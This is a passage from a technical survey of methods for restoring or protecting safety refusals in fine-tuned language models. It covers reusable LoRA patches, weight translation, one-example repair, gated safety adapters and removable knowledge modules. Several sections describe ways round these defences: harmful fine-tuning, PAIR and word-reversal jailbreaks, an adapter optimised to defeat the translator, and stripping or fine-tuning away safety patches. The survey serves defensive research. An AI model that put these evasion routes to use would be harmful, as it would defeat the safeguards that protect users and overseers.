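| Full TRACE | 100.0 | 68.0 |

A patch trained on a single backbone, damaged or not, hardly worked on a customer's model. Li and colleagues suspect that the patch overfits to that one set of weights. Leaving the ordinary data out of either step was even worse. The resulting patches made the model repeat the same few tokens and lowered its MMLU score to the level of guessing.

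### How well the TRACE patch transfers

The tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, with the same three harmful datasets, three ordinary tasks and three mixtures as the RESTA retest.

After training on purely harmful data, all six patched models had a safety rate of 100%. For the largest harmful dataset, SafeRLHF, the best of the other methods reached 23% on Llama and 38% on Qwen. With mixed data, TRACE's safety rates were between 94% and 100%. Task accuracy changed by at most half a point for customers with harmless data and 1.7 points for those with mixed data. The largest loss was in Qwen's mathematics score, which fell from 59% to 57%.

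The patch's training used general instructions and did not include the customers' tasks (dialogue summaries, database queries and school mathematics), so the small change in task accuracy is fairly convincing. The harmful datasets were less independent of the training, because SafeRLHF comes from the same research group as BeaverTails, the source of the patch's harmful examples.

Li and colleagues also let customers train for up to 30 passes over their data instead of five. The lowest safety rate was 98.7%, for Llama after 30 passes over SafeRLHF. Even 30 passes stayed within the amount of harmful training that the patch had been built for. A customer who makes 30 passes over 1,000 examples trains on 30,000 harmful answers in total, while the simulated backbone trained on 50,000.

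TRACE's patch also improved other merging methods. When the same coefficient was used for a malicious and a harmless customer, RESTA's strongest setting gave a safety rate of 74.4% for the malicious customer and a task score of 6.3% for the harmless one. Using TRACE's patch in the same formula raised these figures to 97.8% and 46.3%. Adding the patch directly, with no coefficient to choose, gave 99.7% and 50.4%, so most of the improvement came from the patch rather than the way it was added. Safe LoRA did not improve with TRACE's patch, probably because it uses the safety delta only to choose directions and never adds it to the model.

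The perfect safety rates depend on the judge. For Llama, Li and colleagues used Llama Guard, a classifier that labels answers safe or unsafe. In a second evaluation, with GPT-5.6-Luna applying StrongReject's own scoring rules, patched models still refused 100%, 96% and 94% of requests after training on the three harmful datasets. But the unpatched model trained on 500 harmful examples refused 58% of requests, whereas the classifiers had rated at most 10% of unpatched answers safe on either backbone. The patch therefore raised refusals on that dataset by 38 points rather than 90 when measured by the second evaluation.

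The failed patches in the ablation raise a similar doubt. A model that only repeats tokens can't help anyone do harm, yet the classifier rated just 3% to 5% of these models' answers safe. If the models also repeated tokens when given harmful requests, the classifier's ratings probably depended more on recognisable refusals than on the absence of harmful content.

### What TRACE has not been tested on

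Li and colleagues aim to restore behaviour on clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests. They leave borderline requests and over-refusal to future work, and the three task scores would not reveal over-refusal. The training might cause it, because it uses one fixed refusal for every harmful question and its ordinary data was not chosen to include harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Li and colleagues did not run adaptive attacks either. In their setting, the provider sells access to the finished model without releasing its weights or the patch, so a customer can't use gradients to design training data that defeats the repair. A customer could still submit many fine-tuning jobs and keep whichever model remained unsafe. They consider this too expensive to be practical, but they don't estimate how many jobs it would take.

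The experiments also did not cover models much larger than 9 billion weights, or cases where customers choose a different learning rate. A higher rate could move a customer's model far from the simulated path.

### SafeGene: one adapter with a strength for each layer

*SafeGene* (Wang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) also trains a reusable LoRA, but adjusts its strength for each customer. The method has three stages.

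First, they fine-tune a copy of the aligned model on 320 harmful examples to weaken its safety. They then attach a LoRA to the weakened copy and train it to give safe answers to harmful questions, match the aligned model's token probabilities on those questions, and keep answering ordinary questions. Second, they measure each layer's activations on harmful and harmless text, and keep the LoRA only in the 70% of layers where activations on harmful text are largest relative to those on harmless text.

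In the third stage, the method learns one coefficient $\alpha_\ell$ for each remaining layer $\ell$, using 64 harmful examples and 64 harmless ones from the customer's own task. All coefficients start at 1, and the patched weights are

$$W_{\text{new}}^{(\ell)} = W_{\text{customer}}^{(\ell)} + \alpha_\ell\,\Delta W_{\text{safe}}^{(\ell)}$$

The training objective adds two penalties to the errors on safe and harmless answers:

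$$0.1\sum_\ell(\alpha_\ell - 1)^2 + 0.01\sum_\ell|\alpha_\ell|$$

The first keeps each coefficient near its original value, and the second shrinks those that contribute little.

Wang and colleagues tested five backbones, fine-tuning them separately on each of four harmless tasks (sorting news by topic, judging sentiment, comparing two sentences and answering yes-or-no questions). The table's percentages are averaged over the tasks, and the attack success rates are also averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

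| Backbone | Attack success: before | fine-tuned | SafeGene | Accuracy: fine-tuned | SafeGene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7 | 42.9 | 32.5 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 51.0 | 29.5 | 87.4 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6 | 41.9 | 32.6 | 87.8 | 87.5 |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1 | 23.7 | 11.9 | 93.4 | 94.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7 | 40.2 | 35.8 | 91.0 | 90.3 |
| Average | 32.2 | 39.9 | 28.4 | 90.1 | 90.1 |

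On average, SafeGene more than reversed the damage from fine-tuning, but the repaired models still complied with over a quarter of the harmful requests. Average accuracy was unchanged, largely because GLM gained 5.9 points on news topics. Without that result, average accuracy fell slightly, by about a quarter of a point.

The choice of judge matters even more here. The table relies on Beaver-dam-7B, a small moderation model. Wang and colleagues also used Qwen3.5-Flash to judge 2,400 answers from each version of Qwen2.5-7B. It counted 56 successful attacks before fine-tuning, 80 (3.3%) afterwards and 11 with SafeGene. SafeGene lowers the attack success rate under both judges, but Beaver-dam-7B put the fine-tuned model's rate at 42.9%.

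Most of the improvement came from the fixed LoRA rather than from adjusting its coefficients. On one set of harmful requests, fine-tuning left Qwen2.5-7B with an average attack success rate of 49.6%. The LoRA lowered it to 36.0% with every coefficient set to 1, and to 34.6% after adjustment. These results don't necessarily contradict TRACE's ablation, where a patch trained on a single damaged backbone failed. SafeGene's customers used only harmless data and their models had lost much less safety, so they were easier to repair. The experiment was also unlikely to show much need for separate coefficients, because the customers' models had all suffered similar damage.

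Wang and colleagues tested only single-turn text conversations and did not measure over-refusal. In all four of their tasks, the model chooses between a few labels, so the results show little about whether the patch affects longer answers. A SafeGene module works only on models with a compatible architecture, and the third stage needs data from the customer's task, whereas TRACE does not need any.

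### Neural weight translation

*You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that takes an unsafe LoRA as input and produces a safer one. The method, called neural weight translation (NeWTral), is meant for someone who has downloaded a medical or legal adapter and has neither its training data nor a set of safety examples.

The backbones here are pre-trained models without safety training, so any refusals have to come from the adapter. To make training data, Arazzi and colleagues took datasets from eight fields, including medicine, law and chemistry, and trained two adapters on each dataset. One learned only the field, and the other learned from the same data mixed with safety examples. The translator $\mathcal{T}$ then learned to turn the first kind, $W_u$, into the second, $W_s$:

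$$\mathcal{T}(W_u) \approx W_s$$

Separate networks process the LoRA factors $A$ and $B$ because the factors have different shapes. Each network takes a factor as a long list of numbers, and the same network is used for every layer with factors of that shape.

Arazzi and colleagues found two useful designs with opposite faults. A cautious translator made small changes that preserved the adapter's knowledge but left too much harmful behaviour. An aggressive one removed more of the harmful behaviour but made adapters from different fields almost identical. The final version blends their outputs:

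$$W_{\text{new}} = (1-g)\,\mathcal{T}_{\text{cautious}}(W_u) + g\,\mathcal{T}_{\text{aggressive}}(W_u)$$

A third small network sets $g$, between 0 and 1, for each factor, using simple statistics of the factor's weights and its position in the model. The table gives averages over seven backbones with 7 to 72 billion weights. Attack success is the percentage of answers that Llama Guard labelled unsafe. The last column is the change, in percentage points, in accuracy on questions from the adapter's field.

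| Adapter | Attack success | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the field only | 67.1 | – |
| Trained with safety data | 3.1 | −2.8 |
| Cautious translation | 27.9 | −0.5 |
| Aggressive translation | 11.4 | −23.0 |
| Blended translation | 12.2 | −3.7 |

Blending kept nearly all the safety of the aggressive translator but lost only about a sixth as much accuracy. Averaged over three judges, the attack success rate fell from about 70% to 13%. Arazzi and colleagues also report 88% "knowledge retention", but this measures how closely the new answers resemble the old ones in wording and meaning. The change in accuracy is a better measure of how much knowledge the adapter retains.

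They argue that each adapter needs its own correction because the change that makes a medical adapter safe points in a different direction from the change for a legal adapter. Across fields, the average cosine similarity between these changes was only 0.028, compared with 0.207 between an unsafe adapter and its own safe version. However, two training runs also differ for reasons unrelated to safety, and this noise pushes the cosine towards 0. Comparing two safety corrections from the same field would show how much of the difference is due to the field.

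TRACE's results also count against the stronger conclusion that no fixed patch can work, since a patch only has to produce refusals. Arazzi and colleagues' measurements of activations are consistent with this. Translation moved activations along one refusal direction by 36.7 units for harmful prompts and only 6.1 for harmless questions. Very different changes to the weights can apparently have much the same effect inside the network. The backbones also differed, since TRACE repairs models that once had safety training.

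The method was much less effective on adapters that other people had made. Arazzi and colleagues downloaded 14 from Hugging Face and tested them with 1,000 misuse prompts. The share of answers that were both harmful and coherent fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. It fell from 63% to 16% for one adapter that gave risky financial advice, but rose by 4 and 6 percentage points for two others. Across all prompts, 207 answers changed from harmful to safe and 61 changed from safe to harmful.

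Unlike the tests of TRACE, these experiments included an adaptive attack, PAIR, which automatically rewrites a prompt in response to the model's refusals. PAIR succeeded on 27.9% of attempts against the translated adapters, compared with 71.8% before translation. Reversing the word order of the request succeeded on 32.7%. Both rates are more than double the 12.2% for direct requests, so testing only direct requests would have made the repair look considerably better than it was.

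Someone with a copy of the translator can also defeat it completely. Arazzi and colleagues optimised an adapter so that translation would turn it back into an unsafe one. After translation, it answered 85.0% of harmful questions. The original adapter answered 82.5% before translation and 2.5% after. This is a serious limit for a tool intended for public release, although it matters less for adapters published before the tool existed.

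### Repair with a single safety example

Guo and colleagues restored refusals with ten examples. Zhang, He and colleagues report in *Safety at One Shot* (ICLR 2026) that one is enough. They train the customer's finished model for ten steps on a single question about bypassing security checks, paired with a refusal. The repair is ordinary fine-tuning, so its delta is specific to that customer, but the provider can use the same example for every customer.

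They chose the example from 256 candidates by looking for one that would make the repaired model resemble the aligned model on harmful questions and the customer's model on everything else. For a single candidate $z$, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{harmful}}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}\,\Vert\,\pi_z\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{task}}\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{customer}}\,\Vert\,\pi_z\big)$$

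where $\pi_z$ gives the answer probabilities of the model after training on $z$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. The choice matters. On a damaged Llama-2 model, a general refusal lowered the attack success rate from 95.2% to 0%, but a refusal to write malware left it at 16.4%.

The table gives attack success rates in percent. Before fine-tuning, they were 1.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.6% for Mistral-7B and 12.1% for Qwen2.5-7B.

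| Customer's data | Llama: fine-tuned | repaired | Mistral: fine-tuned | repaired | Qwen: fine-tuned | repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.6 | 0.0 | 29.4 | 16.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 16.4 | 98.8 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 99.4 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 17.0 | 100.0 | 10.6 |
| Mathematics + 1,000 harmful examples | 98.8 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 17.9 | 99.7 | 10.6 |

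Mathematics accuracy did not change in the last row and fell by at most 0.3 points in the first. The repair worked even when the customer's data contained the same question about security checks paired with a harmful answer. With GPT-4.1, Zhang and colleagues had to use ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts.

They attribute the result to the shape of the error gradient on that example. In each layer, 20 directions contained 86% to 95% of its energy, depending on the model. This is less surprising given how short the example is. For one text, the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum with one simple term per token, so it can't have more independent directions than the text has tokens. The directions for the two best general examples also overlapped by 84% to 94% with those for the whole candidate set, which is more informative. But all the candidates teach refusals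 with similar wording, which would produce some of that overlap whatever the questions were about.

Zhang and colleagues also made a patch directly from the gradient, without the ten training steps:

$$\Delta W = -\alpha\,\eta\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

Here $u_i$, $v_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the gradient's output directions, input directions and sizes, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\alpha$ is a coefficient. With $k = 20$, this restored safety to its earlier level, but only when $\alpha$ was between about 1.0 and 1.2. Below 0.8 the attack success rate stayed high, and above 1.2 the model began to refuse so many harmless requests that its task performance dropped rapidly. The range may well be different for another customer.

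They also prove that the number of training steps doesn't depend on the number of weights, provided the error surface curves in only a few directions and satisfies another standard condition. The proof covers only the error on the one safety example, so it can't explain why learning to refuse one question restores refusals to hundreds of others.

The repair did much worse when Li and colleagues tested it with the same example. After training on 100, 500 and 1,000 harmful examples from different datasets, they report safety rates of 100%, 67% and 13% for Llama and 36%, 53% and 2% for Qwen. On a Llama model trained only on harmless database queries, the repair also lowered the task score from 81% to 19%, whereas Zhang and colleagues had seen almost no loss on the same task.

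The two sets of experiments used different harmful requests and judges, and the customers' training may have differed in strength. The judge alone can't explain the loss on database queries, because that score comes from comparing each query with the correct one. Ten training steps at a fixed learning rate can change the weights only by a limited amount, which may not be enough to repair a badly damaged model. The claim that one example is enough regardless of the amount of harmful data therefore holds in the original experiments but not in general.

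### LoRA safety training for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and the training that teaches them to do this often weakens their refusals. Developers usually respond with a second round of safety training, which can lower reasoning scores. Researchers call this loss the "safety tax".

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, report that safety training harms reasoning much less when it is done with LoRA. They trained reasoning models on harmful requests paired with direct refusals, once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA. The LoRA models were about as safe as the fully trained ones, and their reasoning stayed close to the original model's. Full training changed many more directions in each layer, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman think these unnecessary changes disturb the weights used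 for reasoning.

Low rank can't be the whole explanation. TRACE's patch was also a LoRA, and it destroyed the model's ability to write normal text when its second step used only refusals, without ordinary instructions. That patch had to counteract harmful training that kept making the backbone worse, while Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained theirs on one fixed model, which probably requires a much smaller change. Their LoRA can be merged into the reasoning model it was trained on, but reusing it on models that customers had fine-tuned further would run into the same problem as TRACE's single-backbone patches.

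## Safety adapters kept separate from the backbone

A merged patch affects every request, including harmless ones. An operator can instead keep the patch separate from the weights and apply it only to some requests, or vary its strength.

A separate patch is also easier to correct. If it has a fault, the operator can stop loading it and return to the old model. If someone finds a new way around the model's refusals, the operator can retrain the patch without changing the backbone. However, the patch takes some extra memory and adds a delay to each request. A patch that applies only to risky requests also needs a component to identify them, and that component will sometimes be wrong.

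### Policy patches: fifty learned vectors

The lightest separate patch changes no weights at all. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, put a learned prefix in front of the user's text. A language model starts by converting each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Their "policy patch" is 50 such lists, which come from training and don't correspond to real words. If $P$ is the patch and $E_x$ is the embeddings of the user's text, the frozen model receives

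$$[P;\,E_x]$$

In Llama-2-7B each list has 4,096 numbers, so the whole patch has about 200,000. Training first makes the patched model imitate a safer model's answers, then uses pairs of answers to make it favour the safer model's over the original model's. The safer model only has to supply text, so it can come from a different model family.

Arif and colleagues compared the patch with LoRA on prompts chosen to draw out toxic text. They took the highest toxicity score among several continuations of each prompt, then averaged these scores across the prompts.

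| Patch | Trained numbers | Reduction in toxicity | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40 million | 73.08% | 24% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 69.23% | 22.5% |
| Policy patch | 0.2 million | 69.23% | 2.5% |

The rank-1 LoRA is a sixteenth the size of the other LoRA but adds almost the same delay, so most of the delay seems to come from the number of extra operations rather than the size of the adapter. Merging either LoRA would remove the delay, so the 24% comes from keeping that adapter separate. The policy patch is much faster than a separate LoRA, but not faster than a merged one.

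The patch is also quick to send, because its file is 4.71 MB, compared with about 13 GB for a new copy of the model. But the customer's software must accept embeddings as input, so the patch won't work through a text-only interface.

A patch can be separate from the backbone and still apply to every prompt, as the prefix did in these experiments. Its effect on utility depended on the backbone. The share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 85.8% to 23.3% for Llama-3-8B and from 88.3% to 1.7% for Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model. Llama's MMLU score stayed at about 66%, but Aya's fell from 49.4% to 44.0%. The perplexity of Llama's continuations rose from 8.2 to 13.9, so the prefix changed its writing despite its stable MMLU score.

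Combining small patches can also undo what one of them achieved alone. Arif and colleagues trained one patch against toxicity and another against gender bias on Llama-2-7B. The toxicity patch alone lowered the share of toxic outputs from 100% to 43%, but averaging the two patches brought it back to 100%. Training a single patch on toxicity and then on bias, with some toxicity examples mixed back in, gave 58%.

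On three backbones, the patches cut the success rate of PAIR and two other jailbreak attacks from 100% to 0%. But PAIR had only five attempts at each request, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

### Disentangled Safety Adapters

The operator needs a way to recognise harmless requests in order to leave them alone. Running a second language model as a classifier can double the computation. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an adapter that reuses the backbone's computation instead. The adapter is a small network that runs beside the backbone and takes the backbone's activations as input at every layer. It sends nothing back into those layers, so the backbone's computation is the same with or without it.

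One version of the adapter classifies requests or answers as safe or unsafe. AUC, a common measure of such classifiers, is the probability that a random unsafe example gets a higher score than a random safe one. For detecting unsafe requests to Qwen2.5-7B, the adapter's AUC was 0.93, compared with 0.90 for a separate classifier as large as the backbone. The adapter added less than 1% to the computation, while the full-size classifier added 100%. A separate classifier of about the adapter's size also reached 0.90, so the adapter's gain was modest. The gain was much larger for detecting false statements in summaries, where the adapter scored 0.88 and the small separate classifier 0.61.

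A second version changes the answer. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit. The adapter produces its own logits, and the system mixes the two sets:

$$p = \text{softmax}\big((1-g)\,z_{\text{backbone}} + g\,z_{\text{adapter}}\big)$$

Here $z$ stands for the logits, softmax turns them into probabilities and $g$ is the adapter's share, between 0 and 1. An operator can change $g$ at any time without further training. Krishna and colleagues also let the classifier set $g$, with $g = 0$ for requests classified as safe and, in the results below, $g = 1$ for the rest.

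The backbone was Zephyr-7B, a chat model with no explicit safety training, and the adapters were trained on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. MT-Bench rates the quality of conversation out of 10. A lower StrongReject score means safer answers to harmful requests, while a higher JailbreakBench score means more of the answers are safe.

| Version | MT-Bench | MMLU (%) | StrongReject | JailbreakBench (%) |
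|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr without a patch | 7.07 | 51.2 | 0.58 | 15 |
| LoRA on every request | 6.37 | 46.0 | 0.04 | 66 |
| Small side network, flagged requests only | 6.89 | 48.7 | 0.04 | 74 |
| Copy of the last two layers, flagged requests only | 7.07 | 50.2 | 0.11 | 55 |

The last row uses a larger adapter, a copy of the backbone's last two layers with a safety LoRA trained on it. It fully preserved conversation quality but was less safe. With the classifier included, the side network added less than 2% to the computation and the copied layers less than 8%.

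The small side network worked best when Krishna and colleagues applied it only to requests that the classifier flagged. They could then use it at full strength, which cut the StrongReject score by 93% and the MT-Bench score by only about 2%. When they applied it to every request, its best setting cut the StrongReject score by only 45% and the MT-Bench score by 9%, and giving it a larger share made conversation much worse.

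This also means that a harmless request flagged by mistake gets the side network's poorer writing. StrongReject wouldn't show the problem, because it also gives low scores to unhelpful answers. None of the four benchmarks in the table focuses on harmless requests that sound dangerous, which a classifier is most likely to get wrong.

### CLEAR: a safety LoRA with a variable strength

*CLEAR* (2026) replaces the on-off switch with a sliding scale and acts inside the backbone's layers rather than on the final logits. It processes each request in two passes.

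1. The prompt goes through the frozen backbone with the safety LoRA switched off. A small network called the gate takes the averaged activations from three middle and later layers and outputs a risk score $g$ between 0 and 1.
2. The model processes the prompt again and writes its answer with the LoRA multiplied by $g$. For a layer input $h$, each adapted matrix computes

$$h' = (W + g\,\Delta W)\,h$$

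A prompt scoring 0.05 gets a twentieth of the safety LoRA, and one scoring 0.95 gets nearly all of it. The score $g$ is the same for every adapted matrix and every token of the answer, so it acts as a coefficient that the system chooses for each request.

Because of the first pass, the model processes every prompt twice. This adds relatively little computation for a short question with a long answer, but a considerable amount for a long document with a one-line answer. The LoRA and gate need little extra memory. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they have 5.5 million parameters in total, or 0.07% as many as the backbone.

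*CLEAR* uses 128,781 safe and 132,778 unsafe examples from WildJailbreak, a public collection of prompts. Some of the unsafe prompts are disguised, and some of the safe ones resemble attacks. The gate is trained on both groups, with extra weight on these confusing cases. The LoRA adapter is trained only on unsafe prompts paired with safe answers, such as refusals or general safety advice. Unlike TRACE, *CLEAR* can leave ordinary instructions out of the adapter's training, because the gate is supposed to prevent the adapter from being applied to ordinary requests.

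Besides the usual error for a yes-or-no classifier, the gate's training includes a penalty for each pair of an unsafe prompt $u$ and a safe prompt $s$:

$$\max\{0,\; m - (g_u - g_s)\}$$

The penalty disappears once the unsafe prompt's score is higher by at least the margin $m$, and it is largest for pairs with the scores in the wrong order. A slightly higher score for unsafe prompts isn't enough, because the score sets the strength of the patch.

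The table compares CLEAR with training all the weights and with a LoRA that is always on. The attack success column uses HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The next two columns come from XSTest, which includes 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound dangerous. All figures are percentages.

| Model and method | Attack success | Unsafe prompts refused | Over-refusal | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
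| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.3 | 88.5 | 2.8 | 75.1 | 66.8 |
| + all weights trained | 2.0 | 94.0 | 10.8 | 66.3 | 63.9 |
| + LoRA, always on | 0.0 | 82.5 | 6.4 | 66.7 | 64.2 |
| + CLEAR | 0.5 | 92.5 | 4.8 | 73.5 | 63.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 9.5 | 48.5 | 4.8 | 46.5 | 56.7 |
| + all weights trained | 0.0 | 90.0 | 5.2 | 38.1 | 55.5 |
| + LoRA, always on | 1.0 | 88.5 | 4.4 | 38.2 | 54.5 |
| + CLEAR | 0.0 | 96.0 | 9.6 | 41.6 | 55.4 |

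On Llama, CLEAR nearly eliminated successful attacks and lowered the school mathematics score by 1.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the always-on LoRA. Over-refusal rose by five prompts out of 250. On Gemma, over-refusal doubled and was about twice as high as with either ungated method. The adapter was not trained to answer harmless prompts, which may explain why it tends to refuse them when the gate activates it.

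Because the backbone is frozen, the exam scores could not change if $g$ were zero on every exam question. Llama's MMLU score fell by 3.1 points, slightly more than with the always-on LoRA, so $g$ must have been substantial on some of those questions. This may be partly because MMLU covers subjects such as virology and computer security, but Gemma also lost nearly five points on school mathematics, which has little to do with dangerous topics.

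### When the gate gets it wrong

If the gate gives an unsafe prompt a low score, the backbone answers almost as if the patch weren't there. The Llama model above would then rely on its own refusals, which fail for about a third of HarmBench. A customer's model that had lost most of its refusals in fine-tuning would do much worse. CLEAR also sets the score once, before the answer begins, so it can't strengthen the patch if a harmless-looking request leads to a harmful answer.

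Even a good classifier can also flag many harmless requests. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a gate flags 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 95 harmful ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so 98% of the flagged requests are harmless. The patch's effect on harmless requests therefore still matters, though the gate applies the patch to far fewer of them.

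The gate worked better on larger models. *CLEAR* tested four sizes of Qwen2.5, and the gate's AUC rose from 0.78 at 0.5 billion weights to 0.96 at 7 billion. In the three smaller models, however, the gate's average score for unsafe prompts was less than 0.1 higher than for safe ones, so it hardly varied the strength of the patch. The attack success rate still fell to 0.25% in all three, so selective use of the adapter probably doesn't explain much of that success. At 7 billion weights, the difference between the average scores was 0.24, and the model's GSM8K score stayed at 82.2%.

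In one experiment, an attacker searched for small changes to the Gemma model's activations that would make it begin a harmful answer. Depending on the layer, the attack succeeded on 0% to 18.4% of requests with CLEAR and on 31% to 54% with the always-on LoRA. But CLEAR was tested with a second defence, which pushed suspicious activations back towards those of harmless prompts and used the gate's score to set the strength of the push, so the result doesn't isolate the gated LoRA's contribution. The attacker also didn't try to lower the gate's score, which would be the obvious way to defeat it.

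A provider that repairs customers' models may also be unable to reuse one gate across them, because the gate takes the backbone's activations as input and fine-tuning changes those activations. Both sets of experiments paired the gate with the backbone it was trained with, so they don't show whether one gate would work for many customers, as TRACE's patch does. Retraining the gate for each customer would lose some of the convenience of a reusable patch.

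### Who can remove a separate patch

When a model runs on a company's own servers, only someone who controls those servers can switch off its safety adapter, but if the company publishes the backbone and adapter as files, anyone who downloads them can leave the adapter out. They could set $g$ to zero in CLEAR, or omit the 50 vectors of a policy patch. Arif and colleagues count easy removal as an advantage of their patch because it allows a quick rollback, but with public weights it also means that the patch protects only people who choose to use it.

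Such a patch can also be lost by accident. Someone might convert the backbone to another file format, or run it in software that doesn't support a gate, and end up with a model that works normally but lacks the safety adapter.

Merging prevents this kind of accident but does little against deliberate removal. If the publisher has also released the unpatched backbone, a user can download that. Otherwise, the user can fine-tune away the merged model's refusals, which may take only a few harmful examples. Even a short training run is more work than changing a setting, so merging may stop a casual user but not a determined one.

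A separate patch therefore makes the most sense when one operator controls the whole system, wants to update it often and can tolerate the delay. For published weights, a merged patch is the better default, as long as it has little effect on harmless requests.

### Putting the risky knowledge in the removable part

The reverse design avoids this problem. If developers can train dangerous knowledge into a separate part of the network, they can delete that part before publishing the weights, and users have no safety adapter to leave out. This removes knowledge but doesn't teach the model to refuse requests, so a model with no knowledge of virology could still write a threatening letter.

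Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to do this during pre-training, in three steps.

1. Add extra neurons to some of the layers.
2. Train the network on all the data. On text about the risky topic, block or weaken the updates to the original neurons in those layers, so that most of the learning there goes into the extra ones.
3. Delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on harmless text to repair the damage.

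Developers could instead leave the risky text out of the training data, but they would have to find all of it. Cloud and colleagues report that gradient routing also captures related text that nobody labelled, an effect they call absorption. They argue that once the extra neurons contain useful features for the topic, those features also help predict unlabelled text about it. That leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct, so the rest learns less about the topic.

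Researchers tested gradient routing by trying to remove what a 28-million-weight model, trained on children's stories, had learned from stories that mentioned forests or trees. When some of those stories had no label, gradient routing removed more than data filtering did, even after the model was retrained on 64 of the stories. When every story was labelled, data filtering resisted retraining best. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew as the method was applied to more text.

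In a larger test, on a model with 700 million weights, Cloud and colleagues confined learning on 20 virology-related words to a small set of neurons, then deleted those neurons. This raised the loss on general web text by 1.94, more than the 1.69 rise on biology texts. After 32 steps of training on general text and a short retraining on two biology texts, the loss on biology texts was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, while the loss on general text was only 0.03 higher. So the deletion removed some biology knowledge selectively, but this was clear only after the repair.

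In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced the damage by training the rest of the network to work without the removable part. Their method treats text in one of three ways.

| Label | Parts used for the prediction | Parts that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | Whole network | Removable part only |
| Harmless | Network without the removable part | The rest only |
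| None | Whole network | Whole network |

One study trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At any level of general performance, the model performed worse on biology than one trained on filtered data, even when the filter also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Reaching the same general performance took about 6% more computation.

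The removal was also hard to reverse, since it took 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the model's original performance on biology. The strictly filtered model needed the same amount, while a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method applied after training, needed only 13 million. By this measure, deleting the part was about as good as never having trained on the data. But 92 million tokens is a modest amount for a well-funded group, and the model is tiny by current standards. In smaller models, with 8 to 64 million weights, Shilov and colleagues found that less of the unlabelled knowledge leaked into the rest of the network as size increased, which is encouraging for larger models.

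Both methods require a new pre-training run, so they can't help with an existing model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move knowledge within a finished mixture-of-experts model, which has many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The method trains hazardous knowledge into new, removable experts and makes the original ones forget it. Controlling the updates alone, as Shilov and colleagues do, left the original experts with the hazardous knowledge they had learned earlier. The model still scored 68.4% on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of such knowledge, after the new experts were removed.

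The full method did better, but deleting the experts still left 30.5 to 36.6 points of the WMDP biology score in the remaining weights. A separate cleanup step then removed this knowledge. How well the finished model resists retraining will therefore depend on both the cleanup and the deletion.

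## Merging safety with other skills

A developer who wants one model that writes code, solves mathematics problems and refuses harmful requests can combine deltas instead of training for all three at once. Separate teams each fine-tune a copy of the same pre-trained model for one skill, and the developer merges the resulting deltas. Any of the other deltas can interfere with the safety delta. The merging method therefore needs a rule for weights that two deltas change in opposite directions.

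### Plain addition

The simplest method adds $K$ deltas to the pre-trained weights $\theta_0$ with a shared coefficient:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{K}\tau_t$$

With $\lambda = 1/K$, this is the average of the fine-tuned models. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) uses $\lambda = 0.4$ when there is no validation data, as Ilharco and colleagues recommended. Both settings normally add only part of each skill's delta.

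Song and Zheng give a standard bound on how much averaging two models can hurt. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on some set of data and $S$ limits how sharply the error surface curves, then

$$\mathcal{L}\Big(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\Big) \le \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)}{2} + \frac{S}{8}\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

Doubling the length of both deltas quadruples the last term, which is one reason short deltas are easier to merge. But the bound also contains the average error of the two models. If $\mathcal{L}$ measures failures to refuse and the mathematics expert often fails to refuse, the merged model may too, however short the deltas are.

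Suppose the task delta is $(0.8, -0.1, 0.3)$ and the safety delta is $(-0.6, 0.05, 0.4)$. Adding them with a coefficient of 1 gives $(0.2, -0.05, 0.7)$. The first weight changes by only a quarter of its task delta, and in the opposite direction to its safety delta.

### TIES: trim, choose a sign, average what agrees

TIES tries to prevent this kind of cancellation. It has three steps.

1. Trim each delta by keeping the $k$% of entries with the largest absolute values and setting the rest to zero.
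2. For each weight, add up the trimmed entries and choose the sign of the total.
3. For each weight, average only the non-zero entries that have the chosen sign.

The developer then multiplies the result by $\lambda$ and adds it to the pre-trained model. The default recipe keeps the largest 20% of entries and sets $\lambda$ to 1. In the three-weight example, it is easier to keep the two largest entries of each delta.

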